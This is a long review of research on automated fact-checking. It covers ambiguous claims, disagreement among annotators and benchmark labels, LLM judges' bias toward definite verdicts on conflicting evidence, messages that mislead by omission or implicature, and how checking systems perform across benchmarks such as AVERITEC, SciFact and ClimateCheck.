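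Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may do much better at naming readings. Liu and colleagues also ran a case study on political claims. They reasoned that a paraphrase often commits to one reading of an ambiguous sentence, so they generated five paraphrases of each of 200 claims that PolitiFact had checked. They then used a small model, trained to give several labels at once, to predict whether each claim entailed its paraphrases. They flagged a claim as ambiguous if the model gave more than one label for any paraphrase.

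The program found 88.8% of the claims in which PolitiFact's article had mentioned an ambiguity. Its precision was 12.4%, so it flagged about seven other claims for each of those. At those rates, PolitiFact had mentioned an ambiguity in at most 28 of the 200 claims. If the number was 20, the program flagged about 143 claims and filtered out only about 57. The precision is low partly because PolitiFact's articles, which served as the answer key, don't mention every ambiguity. The Trump claim counted as a false positive because the article did not mention its second reading. So did a claim that Rhode Island was "almost dead last" in how long murderers must serve before parole, where "last" could mean the shortest time or the longest, depending on what the speaker thinks a good prison system does. Nobody has a complete list of the ambiguities in those 200 claims, so the true precision is unknown.

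### Unclear items in working benchmarks

Professional fact-checkers run into the same problem. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, evaluated how well AI systems answer questions about the news, and hired specialists with fact-checking experience to label individual claims from the answers. At least two experts judged each claim against outside sources. On the test set of about 300 claims their agreement was 0.39, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

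alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

About a fifth of the test claims were unsupported. If each expert called a fifth of them false, chance alone would produce disagreement on 32% of claims (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and an alpha of 0.39 would mean the experts disagreed on about 20%. Always answering "true" would then match either expert as often as the experts matched each other. In the same project, experts agreed considerably better on whether an answer was politically neutral, with an alpha of 0.72. The detailed flowchart they used to judge neutrality probably helped.

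The experts also had to answer "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted the claim, and "true" otherwise, even for ambiguous claims and legitimate disputes. This default should reduce disagreement, but experts must still decide what counts as a clear contradiction. Wilde and colleagues read the experts' reasons and found that most of the disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts who know the same facts can still differ over how many governments make "most" and what counts as saying it openly.

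The project's AI judge was stricter than its experts. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had flagged as false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the flag was either correct or pointed to a real ambiguity. One answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained, and whether an expert accepts that claim depends on how literally they read "all". The review gives no separate figures for correct flags and ambiguous claims. It also covered only disagreements in which the judge was stricter, so it cannot show how often the experts and the judge were both wrong. Forum AI, which ran the review, has an interest in showing that its judge is reliable.

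For models, the consequence is that some of the mistakes on a leaderboard are mistakes in the answer key. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, assembled 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each a document with a statement that the document either supports or doesn't. They ran four LLMs on every item and set aside those where at least one model disagreed with the official label. Three further LLM checks then tested whether the dissenting model's reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 items for people to read. Two annotators judged each one, and the results were:

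| Outcome for the 344 items | Number | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Official label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

When a strong model contradicted the official label and gave reasons that passed the checks, the model was clearly wrong only about one time in five. Removing the ambiguous items and correcting the wrong labels raised the macro-F1 score of OpenAI's o1 from 72.7 to 85.4 out of 100. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, rose from 73.4 to 81.2 but fell from second place to fifth.

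The ranking change is real, but the method was biased towards producing it. People reviewed only items where a large LLM had rejected the label, so corrections could only move labels towards the large LLMs' judgments. A wrong label that all four models accepted would have stayed in the benchmark, so the share of unclear items is a minimum. Before the count began, an LLM had also removed about 42% of the original items because their statements, such as "This is not considered overpopulation," made little sense on their own.

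In this study, "ambiguous" covers any item on which the annotators still disagreed, or which either of them thought debatable, after a second look at some of the conflicting answers. Only 29.6% of the ambiguous items involved the language of the claim. In 37.7%, the document left something out, for example by giving only a person's surname when the claim used the full name. Another 20.1% depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. In 10.1%, the question was how much rounding to allow, as when a document gives 1,000.3 and the claim gives 1,000. Better-written claims would fix some of these items, but many would require a rule about how charitable annotators should be.

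### Whether fact-checking has right answers

Political scientists had argued about these problems before the recent benchmarks existed. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected to fact-checking organisations giving a single rating to a statement that contains several facts, and to their rating predictions. They thought both habits rest on the assumption that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation, which they called a "naïve political epistemology". A fact-checker who assumes this will see a politician who disagrees as a liar, when the two may be having a genuine political argument.

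Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, accusing them of overgeneralising from anecdotes. She presented a study where fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts, and argued that fact-checking remains useful as long as politicians practise unambiguous deception. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since fact-checkers might agree because they all have access to the truth or because they share the same political biases. He also thought she had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or the causes of social or economic trends.

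In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) later compared the verdicts of Snopes and PolitiFact on 749 claims that both had checked. After adjusting for small differences between the two rating scales, they found only one conflict. Chance cannot explain this agreement, because even if each organisation rated 90% of its claims false, they would agree by chance only 82% of the time.

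Snopes and PolitiFact wouldn't necessarily agree on every claim. Both organisations choose what to check, and a claim that both have chosen is likely to be a popular and fairly definite one, such as an invented quotation. The adjustment can also hide disagreement, because one organisation may call a claim "mostly false" and the other "false" when they have read it differently. Vague and half-true claims would show up in these differences. The experts in *NewsBench*, who had to give true or false labels to claims they hadn't chosen, agreed much less.

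Uscinski is right that shared bias could produce agreement, but it is a poor explanation for agreement about a doctored photograph and a more plausible one for agreement about whether a tax cut "caused" a recovery. A direct test would have people with opposed politics independently check the same assigned claims. If they agreed, shared political bias would be an unlikely reason.

AMBIENT partly supports both sides. Agreement rose sharply once the sentence had one reading, so much of what looks like dispute over facts is dispute over wording, which a fact-checker can remove by saying which reading the verdict applies to. That supports Amazeen's view that there are clear cases. It also supports the complaint about single ratings, because one label for a statement with two readings or three facts leaves out information the reader needs. But the AMBIENT pairs come with their evidence supplied,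 and few resemble an argument about economic causes. Settling on one reading of such a claim may not reduce the dispute over it.

People also disagree about which sentences contain checkable claims. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark the sentences in AI-written answers that contained a verifiable factual claim. Agreement (alpha) was 0.44 in the first practice round, before the annotators had discussed their differences, and 0.72 in the final one. Uscinski wants fact-checkers to respect the line between checkable and uncheckable claims, and trained people can learn to draw it fairly consistently, but they don't start out agreeing on it.

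### Leaving unclear sentences out

Claimify, a program built by Metropolitansky and Larson, splits long texts into short claims for checking and drops sentences whose meaning is too uncertain. Checking a long text usually involves such a program, but most of them assume that every sentence has a recoverable meaning. In Claimify's first stage, an LLM removes opinions, advice and speculation. In the second, the LLM looks for referential and structural ambiguity and assesses whether readers given the question and the neighbouring sentences would probably agree on one interpretation. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that interpretation explicit. If not, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops it. A final stage splits the remaining sentences into separate claims.

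Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that credits AI with progress in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. Claimify can match each company to its field if the nearby text explains that A makes solar panels and B saves water on farms, but it discards the sentence if the text just calls both companies "environmental pioneers".

If a program guesses a claim's meaning wrongly, the checker may give a confident verdict on something nobody said. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. A program might extract "John Smith supports government regulations", find that he opposes regulation of healthcare, and call the claim false. To measure this risk, they took each extracted claim, wrote a version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on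 both versions, and compared the verdicts. With Google searches, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 11.9% to 13.0% of those from three other programs. Some of these differences must arise because the two searches returned different pages. Still, missing context appears to be a common source of error, and Claimify reduces it only slightly.

Claimify drops a whole sentence if it cannot resolve an ambiguity in it, even when other parts are clear. It dropped one sentence that cited the broadcaster CNN on solar power because it could not determine which year "10 years from now" meant, or whether the prediction was CNN's or the writer's. The sentence also said that solar power emits no greenhouse gas, a claim that could have been checked. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how often the disambiguation stage was right. That stage looks for only two kinds of ambiguity,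 so it does not catch a vague word such as "most".

The Claimify researchers tested it on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which has nothing to gain from being unclear, though a politician or an advertiser may. Liu and colleagues point out that ambiguity lets a speaker mislead people and avoid responsibility for it. If a checker skips every unclear sentence, such a speaker can avoid a verdict by being vague. For political speech, it would be better to publish the possible readings of an unclear sentence, or at least to tell users which sentences the program skipped.

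### A verdict for mixed evidence

The other remedy keeps the claim and gives it the verdict "conflicting evidence", which helps only if the checker uses that label. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested whether LLM judges do, using 285 claims from *AVERITEC*, 150 of which had "conflicting evidence" as the official verdict. Each judge received the evidence that the human annotators had collected, so it could not miss one side because of a poor search. Xu counted how often the judge nevertheless answered "supported" or "refuted".

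A panel of three models, voting by majority, chose a side on 18.7% of the conflicting claims. Four newer models, each working alone, did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. The instructions strongly favoured the right answer. They listed the situations that call for "conflicting", told the models not to reduce such a claim to "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". When the instructions only named the four labels, the four newer models chose a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

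The panel of judges also chose a side on 6 of the 35 claims labeled "not enough evidence", or 17%, about the same rate as for conflicting claims. On a second dataset, three of the four newer models did worse on missing evidence than on conflicting evidence. So the problem seems to be a general bias toward definite answers. One possible cause, which Xu mentions but the study didn't test, is that common scoring methods give an admission of uncertainty no more credit than a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

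Two of the four judges often identified the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence in a fresh conversation, without mentioning verdicts, and asked whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had earlier picked one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. When the evidence pointed one way and the model had answered correctly, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed a check that Xu had set in advance for whether the question worked, so the study doesn't show whether they could identify the conflict. The question may also have prompted models to identify conflicts that played no part in their original verdicts.

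These rates depend on the official labels being right, and Xu started an independent review of the labels but did not finish it. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a caution about patients with lung disease who wear tight-fitting masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, which Xu counts as an error. Many doctors would probably agree with the panel, since most people who make the claim mean masks in general. The right label depends on whether an unqualified claim is meant to cover exceptional patients. If many of the 150 labels are like this one, the judges' true error rate is lower than the study suggests.

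Xu tried a more cautious rule, under which the panel reported a conflict if any of its three members found one. The panel then correctly labeled 89% of the conflicting claims, up from 77%, but its accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 67%. That may be a good tradeoff for a newsroom that reviews every doubtful claim by hand. But publicly labeling the evidence on a plainly false post as "conflicting" would make the post look more credible than it is.

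## Content analyses of messages that mislead without a false statement

A message can mislead even when every sentence is true and nobody disputes what the sentences mean. A program that checks one claim at a time will usually pass such a message. Researchers study these messages by comparing the conclusion each one leads readers to draw with the conclusion the evidence supports.

### Ways to mislead

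An implicature, in linguistics, is something a statement suggests without saying. In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that "a healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and that US health officials were investigating. Readers expect a headline to put two facts together for a reason, so this one suggests that the vaccine killed him. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media probably never open the article, as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) points out.

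Other headlines mislead by omission. The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US presidential election, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them for Donald Trump. The story was real, but the headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

Presenting figures selectively is a kind of omission. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, discusses a post that used accurate numbers to compare changes in a US poverty measure under Trump and Joe Biden. The post encouraged readers to conclude that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had raised it, but gave too little context about the pandemic, the temporary relief programmes and the choice of poverty measure.

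A genuine photograph can also mislead in the wrong context. Someone who posts an old picture of a flooded street during a new storm may write no caption, so a claim checker has no statement to check. A detector has to determine the picture's original date and location.

Satire, by contrast, makes false statements that the writer expects readers to recognise as jokes, and it misleads only when they don't. This can easily happen when someone shares a screenshot without the name of the site. The 2016 story that the Pope had endorsed Trump came from a website that described its articles as satire or fantasy. A *Science* feature republished by the Pulitzer Center uses it as an example of clearly false news. A claim checker would correctly refute the story, but would need information about the source to tell satire from a hoax.

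### A post that passes every check

Consider this invented post: "In August 2022, 58% of the Americans who died of COVID-19 were vaccinated. In autumn 2021, it was about 30%."

Both sentences match the official data. In *Why Do Vaccinated People Represent Most COVID-19 Deaths Right Now?*, an analysis for the health research organisation KFF, Cox, Amin and colleagues (2022) found that vaccinated people made up about 3 in 10 COVID-19 deaths in autumn 2021 and about 6 in 10 by August 2022. Of those who died that August, 22% had received only the first course of doses, 36% had received a booster and 42% were unvaccinated, according to the US television station KGW.

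Many readers would conclude that the vaccines had stopped working. But the post leaves out how many people were vaccinated. Drug Topics, a pharmacy magazine, reports KFF's figure that 79% of adults had completed the first course, which allows a rough calculation:

| | Share of adults | Share of deaths | Deaths ÷ adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 79% | 58% | 0.73 |
| Not vaccinated | 21% | 42% | 2.00 |

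An unvaccinated adult was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to die of COVID-19 (2.00 ÷ 0.73). This ratio understates the protection, because the elderly were both the most at risk and the most likely to be vaccinated. The Washington Times (2022) reported that, according to KFF, unvaccinated people died at six times the rate of people who had received their first two doses. The vaccinated share of deaths also rises as more people get vaccinated, and it would be 100% if everyone were vaccinated.

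The post is invented, but *The Washington Post* ran a headline with much the same message in November 2022. The article explained the reasons, but according to PolitiFact, social media users shared the headline without the article, and one Instagram caption said the "experimental jab was pointless". The newspaper later changed the headline. The National Academies committee uses the original as an example of a factually correct headline that can still mislead.

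The post leaves out context, so it fits the *AVERITEC* verdict "conflicting evidence", but to reach that verdict a checker would have to look up vaccination rates, which neither sentence mentions.

### Coding how messages mislead

Yi defines a message's misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation it encourages and the one that the evidence and context support, whether or not its individual statements are true. Yi's framework, Reader-Centric Misleadingness Understanding (RCMN), records five things about each message: how it misleads, what readers will probably conclude, what the evidence supports, how emotional it is, and its apparent purpose.

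The messages came from a collection of 260,863 fact-check records. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted evidence from the fact-checker's article. Human annotators then checked a model's proposed labels against the evidence, and an adjudicator settled the difficult cases. The finished dataset has 2,216 messages from 2019 to 2025, nearly half of them checked by PolitiFact. Of these, 2,052 received a main mechanism:

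| Main mechanism | What the message does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | Encourages a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | 24.8% |
| Exaggeration | Overstates size, frequency, severity or certainty | 22.8% |
| Omission | Leaves out relevant facts or selects favourable ones | 17.6% |
| Fabrication | Invents or alters content | 16.1% |
| Wrong context | Presents real content with the wrong time, place or event | 11.2% |
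| Misattribution | Credits words or actions to the wrong person or source | 7.5% |

Unsupported inference, omission and wrong context make up 54% of the total, and all three can mislead without a false sentence. The other three categories usually need one. These shares come from material that fact-checkers chose to examine, so they may be quite different for ordinary posts. RCMN has no category for satire, so coders would probably have to code the Pope story as fabrication.

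The categories also overlap. The post about vaccinated deaths both omits a fact and encourages an unsupported inference, so a coder has to decide which is the main mechanism. Yi reports that 774 messages had a second check but gives no figure for inter-annotator agreement, so it is unclear how often two coders would choose the same category. The finding that none of the messages coded as not misleading had a "distortive" purpose is close to circular, because RCMN defines that purpose partly by misleading presentation.

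Yi then tested five models on the same messages. Each model received the claim and a short note about who made it, where and in what setting, but not the fact-checker's evidence. When the models wrote what readers would conclude, 84% to 97% of their answers fully matched the reference answer. They were much worse at naming the mechanism. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.17 to 0.52, with Claude Fable 5 highest, and no model's F1 for omission exceeded 0.46. Low scores for omission are to be expected, since the omitted facts are not in the message.

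The notes made the first task easier. For example, the governor of West Virginia posted that credit card debt had passed $1 trillion, and the note explained that he was criticising Biden's economic policies. The dataset also contains only 63 messages that the fact-checkers' articles confirmed, too few to show how often the models would flag ordinary posts as misleading.

### How much effect these messages have

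Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effect of vaccine content on Facebook in a 2024 paper in *Science*. They reasoned that content changes behaviour on a large scale only if it is persuasive and many people see it, so they measured persuasiveness and exposure separately and combined the results.

According to MIT Sloan, the researchers measured persuasion by showing thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories in randomised experiments and recording how the headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines on features such as plausibility and political leaning. The feature that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. The researchers then used ratings and language software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links popular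 on Facebook from January to March 2021, and weighted each link's predicted effect by its number of views.

CIDRAP (2024), an infectious-disease news service, reports that researchers estimated that links flagged as false by fact-checkers lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

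Exposure explains the difference. Flagged links had 8.7 million views, or about 0.037 per user among Facebook's 233 million US users. Seeing a false claim lowered intentions by about 1.5 points, so the average effect per user was about 0.037 × 1.5 = 0.056 points, close to the published 0.05. The *Tribune* headline alone had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

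The ratio compares flagged with unflagged content, not false with true content. The unflagged content includes false stories that fact-checkers never reached. Websites rated as low in credibility received 5.1% of views, compared with 0.3% for flagged links. Facebook reduces the distribution of posts that its fact-checkers rate false, so flagging may have kept some flagged links' view counts low. An accurate report of a real side effect would also count as vaccine-sceptical, because the researchers measured the harm that a headline implied.

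The absolute effects are less certain than the ranking. The experiments measured intentions, and people probably pay more attention to a headline in a survey than in a feed. If a person's fifth alarming headline has less effect than the first, adding up views overstates the effect, especially for the unflagged links, because people saw many more of them. Allen calls the researchers' estimate that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this content "back-of-the-envelope". The American Psychological Association's review, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions in experiments. This is compatible with the Facebook estimate, in which small effects add up over a very large audience.

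### Detectors that look for missing facts

A detector cannot find an omission by reading the message alone, so it needs a second text for comparison. In *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare a post with news from the days before it appeared. Their system, OmiGraph, selects the articles closest to the post in topic and splits the post and articles into short segments. An LLM then compares the post's segments with those from the articles and notes whether the post leaves something out and why, for example "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". A neural network combines these notes with the text and passes the result to an ordinary misinformation detector.

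Adding OmiGraph to a detector built on BERT raised macro-F1 from 71.1 to 75.3 out of 100 on English posts, and from 78.5 to 84.1 on Chinese ones. At least half of the English gain did not require comparing posts with real news reports. The score was 73.4 when the researchers had an LLM imagine the missing information instead of retrieving articles, and 74.2 when they also gave the LLM a list of common types of omission.

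The test labels also separate only real news from misinformation, so a correct answer doesn't show that the system found a misleading omission. In one of the paper's examples, a post says that Chicago officials adopted a policy of protecting "criminal aliens who prey on their residents". OmiGraph finds that the post omits a report that the city planned to sue the Trump administration over a funding threat. The report is relevant background, but a fact-checker would probably object first to what the post says.

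Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, have an LLM write the missing fact instead of the motive. In their example, an article describes a violent crackdown on unarmed demonstrators, while other reports from the time say that only two officers were on duty and the protesters had tried to storm government buildings. The system retrieves three articles from the previous week, and the LLM writes a short phrase for each fact that is in an article but missing from a sentence of the post. The system scored 78.6 on the English posts and 88.7 on the Chinese ones, 2.56 and 2.84 points above OmiGraph. Without the retrieved articles, the English score fell by 4.4 points.

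Li, Jian and colleagues' lead over OmiGraph is uncertain because they copied OmiGraph's scores from its paper instead of running it themselves. Their English accuracy of 80.8% also doesn't match their F1 scores, which imply about 78.7%. A bigger problem for both systems is that the English posts average about 1.4 sentences, so almost any news article contains facts that the posts leave out.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, make a more natural comparison, between a news preview (the headline and picture that people see in a feed) and the article it links to. Two LLMs independently described what a reader would conclude from the preview and then from the article, and judged whether the difference changed the reader's understanding of the event. The researchers kept only the previews on which both models agreed. The resulting benchmark has 6,000 previews, half of them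 misleading. Three human annotators largely agreed with the labels (kappa of at least 0.81). Missing background was the main problem in 67% of the misleading previews.

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, detected 42% of the misleading previews, and a version with 235 billion detected 76%. A version of the small model that reasons at length before answering detected 71%, but its precision was 69%, compared with 89% for the ordinary small model. OMGuard, a version of the small model trained on explanations of why previews were misleading, detected 88% and wrongly flagged 16% of the good previews. If one preview in ten were misleading, those rates would give a precision of 38%. Precision in real use would probably be even lower, because the benchmark leaves out the previews on which the LLMs disagreed.

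OMGuard also rewrites headlines, adding at most three words, and it successfully detected and corrected 75% of misleading previews. Three words can be enough when the problem is missing background. Adding "nine" to the ballots headline, for example, would have helped a great deal.

### Who decides which context matters

Every message leaves out most facts, so anyone who calls one misleading has to decide which missing facts matter. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that people commonly use the word "misinformation" for claims that are "subjectively considered misleading" but not objectively false. The philosopher Dan Williams, whom the National Academies committee quotes, argues that "there can't be a science of misleading content".

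The vaccine example shows why the objection is reasonable. Adding the share of adults who were vaccinated makes the vaccine look better, while adding the other reasons experts gave for the trend, that protection fades and that few people had received updated boosters, makes it look worse. A health official and a vaccine sceptic could each add one of these facts and accuse the other of omission.

One way to make the choice of context less arbitrary is to identify the conclusion first and then ask which facts would change it. The conclusion that vaccination was pointless is still wrong after accounting for fading protection, because unvaccinated people were still dying at a much higher rate. This method requires knowing what readers actually conclude, which researchers can find out by asking a sample of them. The Facebook study came close by measuring how headlines changed people's intentions.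 RCMN relies on an LLM's proposals and a few annotators' judgments, and Yi concedes that different readers may understand the same message differently.

Another reply is to take the context from the publisher, as Li, Wu and colleagues do. A newspaper has little reason to object when its headline is judged against its own article. But this approach fails when the article is misleading too, since a one-sided article will agree with its one-sided headline.

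Rand and his colleagues take a more practical view in *Scientific American*. They accept that research on misleading content invites accusations of bias and that universal agreement is unlikely, but they think such content accounts for most of the problem. Cato also holds that meaningful misinformation is a small share of online content, and flagged falsehoods did receive only 0.3% of vaccine-related views on Facebook. But a definition narrow enough to avoid most disputes excludes the *Tribune* headline, and including it requires a judgment about context.

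The objection is strongest when the missing context is in dispute. Death rates can settle what the vaccine post leaves out, but economists can reasonably disagree about how much of a change in poverty came from the pandemic and how much from a president's policies. For claims like that, a checker should probably supply the missing facts, as some notes on X do when they add "missing important context", rather than issue a verdict of "misleading". The checker still has to choose which facts to include, but readers can see and dispute that choice.

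## Benchmark tests of checking claims against evidence

A system that reads only the message can't detect that a fact has been left out, so most current systems also search for evidence. Researchers test these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of claims with official verdicts. A system can score well by finding the right evidence and interpreting it correctly, but also by reproducing an answer from its training data, guessing from the claim's wording or finding a fact-check that a journalist had already published.

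### One claim, step by step

Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave the annotators of *AVERITEC* this claim as a worked example: "Biden lead disappears in NV, AZ, GA, PA on 11 November 2020." The claim is about the US presidential election held the week before, and the abbreviations stand for Nevada, Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania.

A checker first decides whether a claim is worth checking. The choice is easy when the claim is about a fact and many people would act on it. In the yearly CheckThat! contest, described in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026), the next step is to search for earlier fact-checks, since false claims often return in new words.

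The checker then splits the claim into parts it can verify separately, here one for each state. Each part needs enough context to make sense alone, such as which election it refers to.

The next step is to search for evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a simple system for others to improve on, and it uses the usual method. It searches Google for the claim's verbs, nouns and adjectives, and for questions that an LLM writes about the claim. For each search it keeps the first 30 results published before the claim.

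These pages contain too many sentences for the final step, so the system scores each one with a formula called BM25, which looks at the words the sentence shares with the claim and gives more weight to rare words. The system keeps the top 100 sentences. For each one, an LLM writes a question that the sentence answers, and a smaller model then picks the three most relevant pairs of question and answer.

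To reach a verdict, the system labels each pair as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. If the relevant pairs all support the claim or all refute it, that is the verdict. If some support it and others refute it, the verdict is "conflicting evidence", and if no pair is relevant, it is "not enough evidence". A final model writes the justification.

In the worked example, the evidence is that major news organisations had projected Biden as the winner in Nevada, Arizona and Pennsylvania, but none had done so in Georgia. The verdict is "refuted", and the justification given is that his lead had not disappeared if many outlets expected him to win. The guidelines allow this verdict even though Georgia is unsettled, because refuting one part of a claim is enough to refute the whole. The verdict is right, but the evidence is indirect, because a projection is a forecast of the final result,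 while the vote counts would have shown who was leading.

Errors compound along such a chain. If each of six steps worked 90% of the time and their failures were independent, the whole chain would work only 53% of the time.

### FEVER and AVERITEC

FEVER, a 2018 competition based on Wikipedia, tested systems on claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, altering what a sentence said to make false ones. This made scoring simple, because the organisers knew which sentences settled each claim and could give credit only to systems that found them. But these claims nearly always have a close match in Wikipedia, while the claims that journalists check often have no close match anywhere.

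*AVERITEC* uses real claims instead of artificial ones. Schlichtkrull and colleagues started from 8,000 fact-checking articles and removed duplicates and pages that no longer opened. One annotator extracted the claim from each remaining article. A second wrote questions whose answers would settle the claim, answered them from sources linked in the article or from a search limited to earlier documents, and gave a verdict. A third, who couldn't see the article, gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they differed again, the project dropped the claim.

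The blind verdict is the best feature of this design. In some older datasets, the official label depends on information that is in the fact-checking article but not in the listed evidence, so a system could read the evidence correctly and still be marked wrong.

The project also removed predictions, opinions and claims that depended on an image. In the second round, annotators could mark a claim "too vague", as with "Ohio is the best state". They made other vague claims more specific using details from the article. For example, a claim that Amazon was hurting towns and states could become a claim that states were losing tax revenue because of Amazon. The speaker may have meant lost shops or jobs, so the benchmark's claims are clearer than those a platform has to check.

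The label "conflicting evidence" covers disputes between sources and also true claims that leave out context. The guidelines give the invented example "Alice has never lost an election" when she has only ever run unopposed. The label also covers a claim that Alice supports a policy she opposed until recently. Systems have done very badly on this label. With the human annotators' own evidence, the simple system had an F1 of 0.15 on these claims, compared with 0.74 on refuted ones. This is partly because its rule treats any mixture of supporting and refuting answers as a conflict, even when one answer just adds background.

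### Crediting the verdict only with the evidence

Matching exact sentences doesn't work on the open web, where many pages contain the same fact. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore compare the system's questions and answers with the human ones using METEOR, a measure of how similar two texts are in wording. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for synonyms. A system may submit up to ten pairs of question and answer, and the scoring program matches each human pair with at most one of them, choosing the matches that give the highest total:

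evidence score = highest total similarity ÷ number of human pairs

Suppose the annotators wrote three pairs and the best matches have similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The evidence score is their sum divided by three, or 0.3. This is above the recommended cutoff of 0.25, so the system gets credit for the claim if its verdict is also right. If it had found only the first pair, its evidence score would be 0.17, and it would get no credit even for a correct verdict. The *AVERITEC* score is the share of claims for which a system gets credit.

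This rule denies credit for correct verdicts that lack adequate evidence. GPT-3.5, which had no search tool, scored a macro-F1 of 0.39 on verdicts, compared with 0.23 for the simple system, but its *AVERITEC* score was lower, at 0.10 against 0.15. For instance, it correctly called a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens "supported", but cited a statement by the US Department of Agriculture that does not exist.

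The rule would also reject many good fact-checks by humans. When a second group of annotators rechecked 100 of the claims, their questions and answers scored an average of only 0.22 against the first group's. For one claim, an annotator looked up South Africa's rank in alcohol consumption among African countries, while another looked up litres per person. Both approaches are reasonable, but the resulting questions and answers share few words. The score also can't detect an invented answer if its wording is close enough to the human one. Schlichtkrull and colleagues recommend human judges as a more reliable alternative.

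Their small test of searching shows what goes wrong better than either score does. They examined 20 claims by hand and found that searches based on the claim and the LLM's questions returned useful evidence for 9, while searches based on the human annotators' questions would have done so for 16. Much of the difficulty was therefore in thinking of the right question.

### The same systems on other subjects

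Developers usually build a checking system for one benchmark and report its score on that benchmark. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine models on four datasets. Besides *AVERITEC*, they used SciFact, which has expert-written claims about biomedical research; ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with 394,269 scientific abstracts; and ClimateFEVER, which checks climate claims against Wikipedia.

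SANCTUARY and AIC CTU are the runner-up and winner of the 2025 *AVERITEC* contest. The table gives macro-F1 for these two and some of the simpler models:

| Model | Reads evidence? | AVERITEC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Classifier on the claim's words | No | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
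| AIC CTU | Yes | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

SANCTUARY was the best system on SciFact by a wide margin, but on ClimateCheck it did no better than random guessing. A classifier given only the claim, without any evidence, scored nearly twice as high on ClimateCheck. This suggests that the true and false posts in ClimateCheck differ in wording, so the classifier's score does little to show whether it could check a new claim.

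The search step probably explains much of SANCTUARY's drop. A post such as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast" shares almost no vocabulary with a scientific abstract. SANCTUARY retrieved only 26% of the relevant abstracts even when it returned 20 per claim, compared with 68% on SciFact.

The contest winner also depends on the measure. On *AVERITEC*, SANCTUARY's verdicts were more accurate than AIC CTU's, 71% against 61%, but AIC CTU had an *AVERITEC* score of 0.54 against SANCTUARY's 0.22. AIC CTU was apparently much better at producing evidence similar to the annotators'. A newsroom might therefore prefer AIC CTU if it wants sources to read, but not if it wants only verdicts.

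To test how much retrieval matters, Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with gold evidence, which human annotators had chosen. The accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. This is right for most of the datasets but incomplete for ClimateCheck, where Llama 70B was 35% accurate with retrieved evidence. A gain of 15 points would take it to about 50%, still well below the 60% of the classifier that read no evidence.

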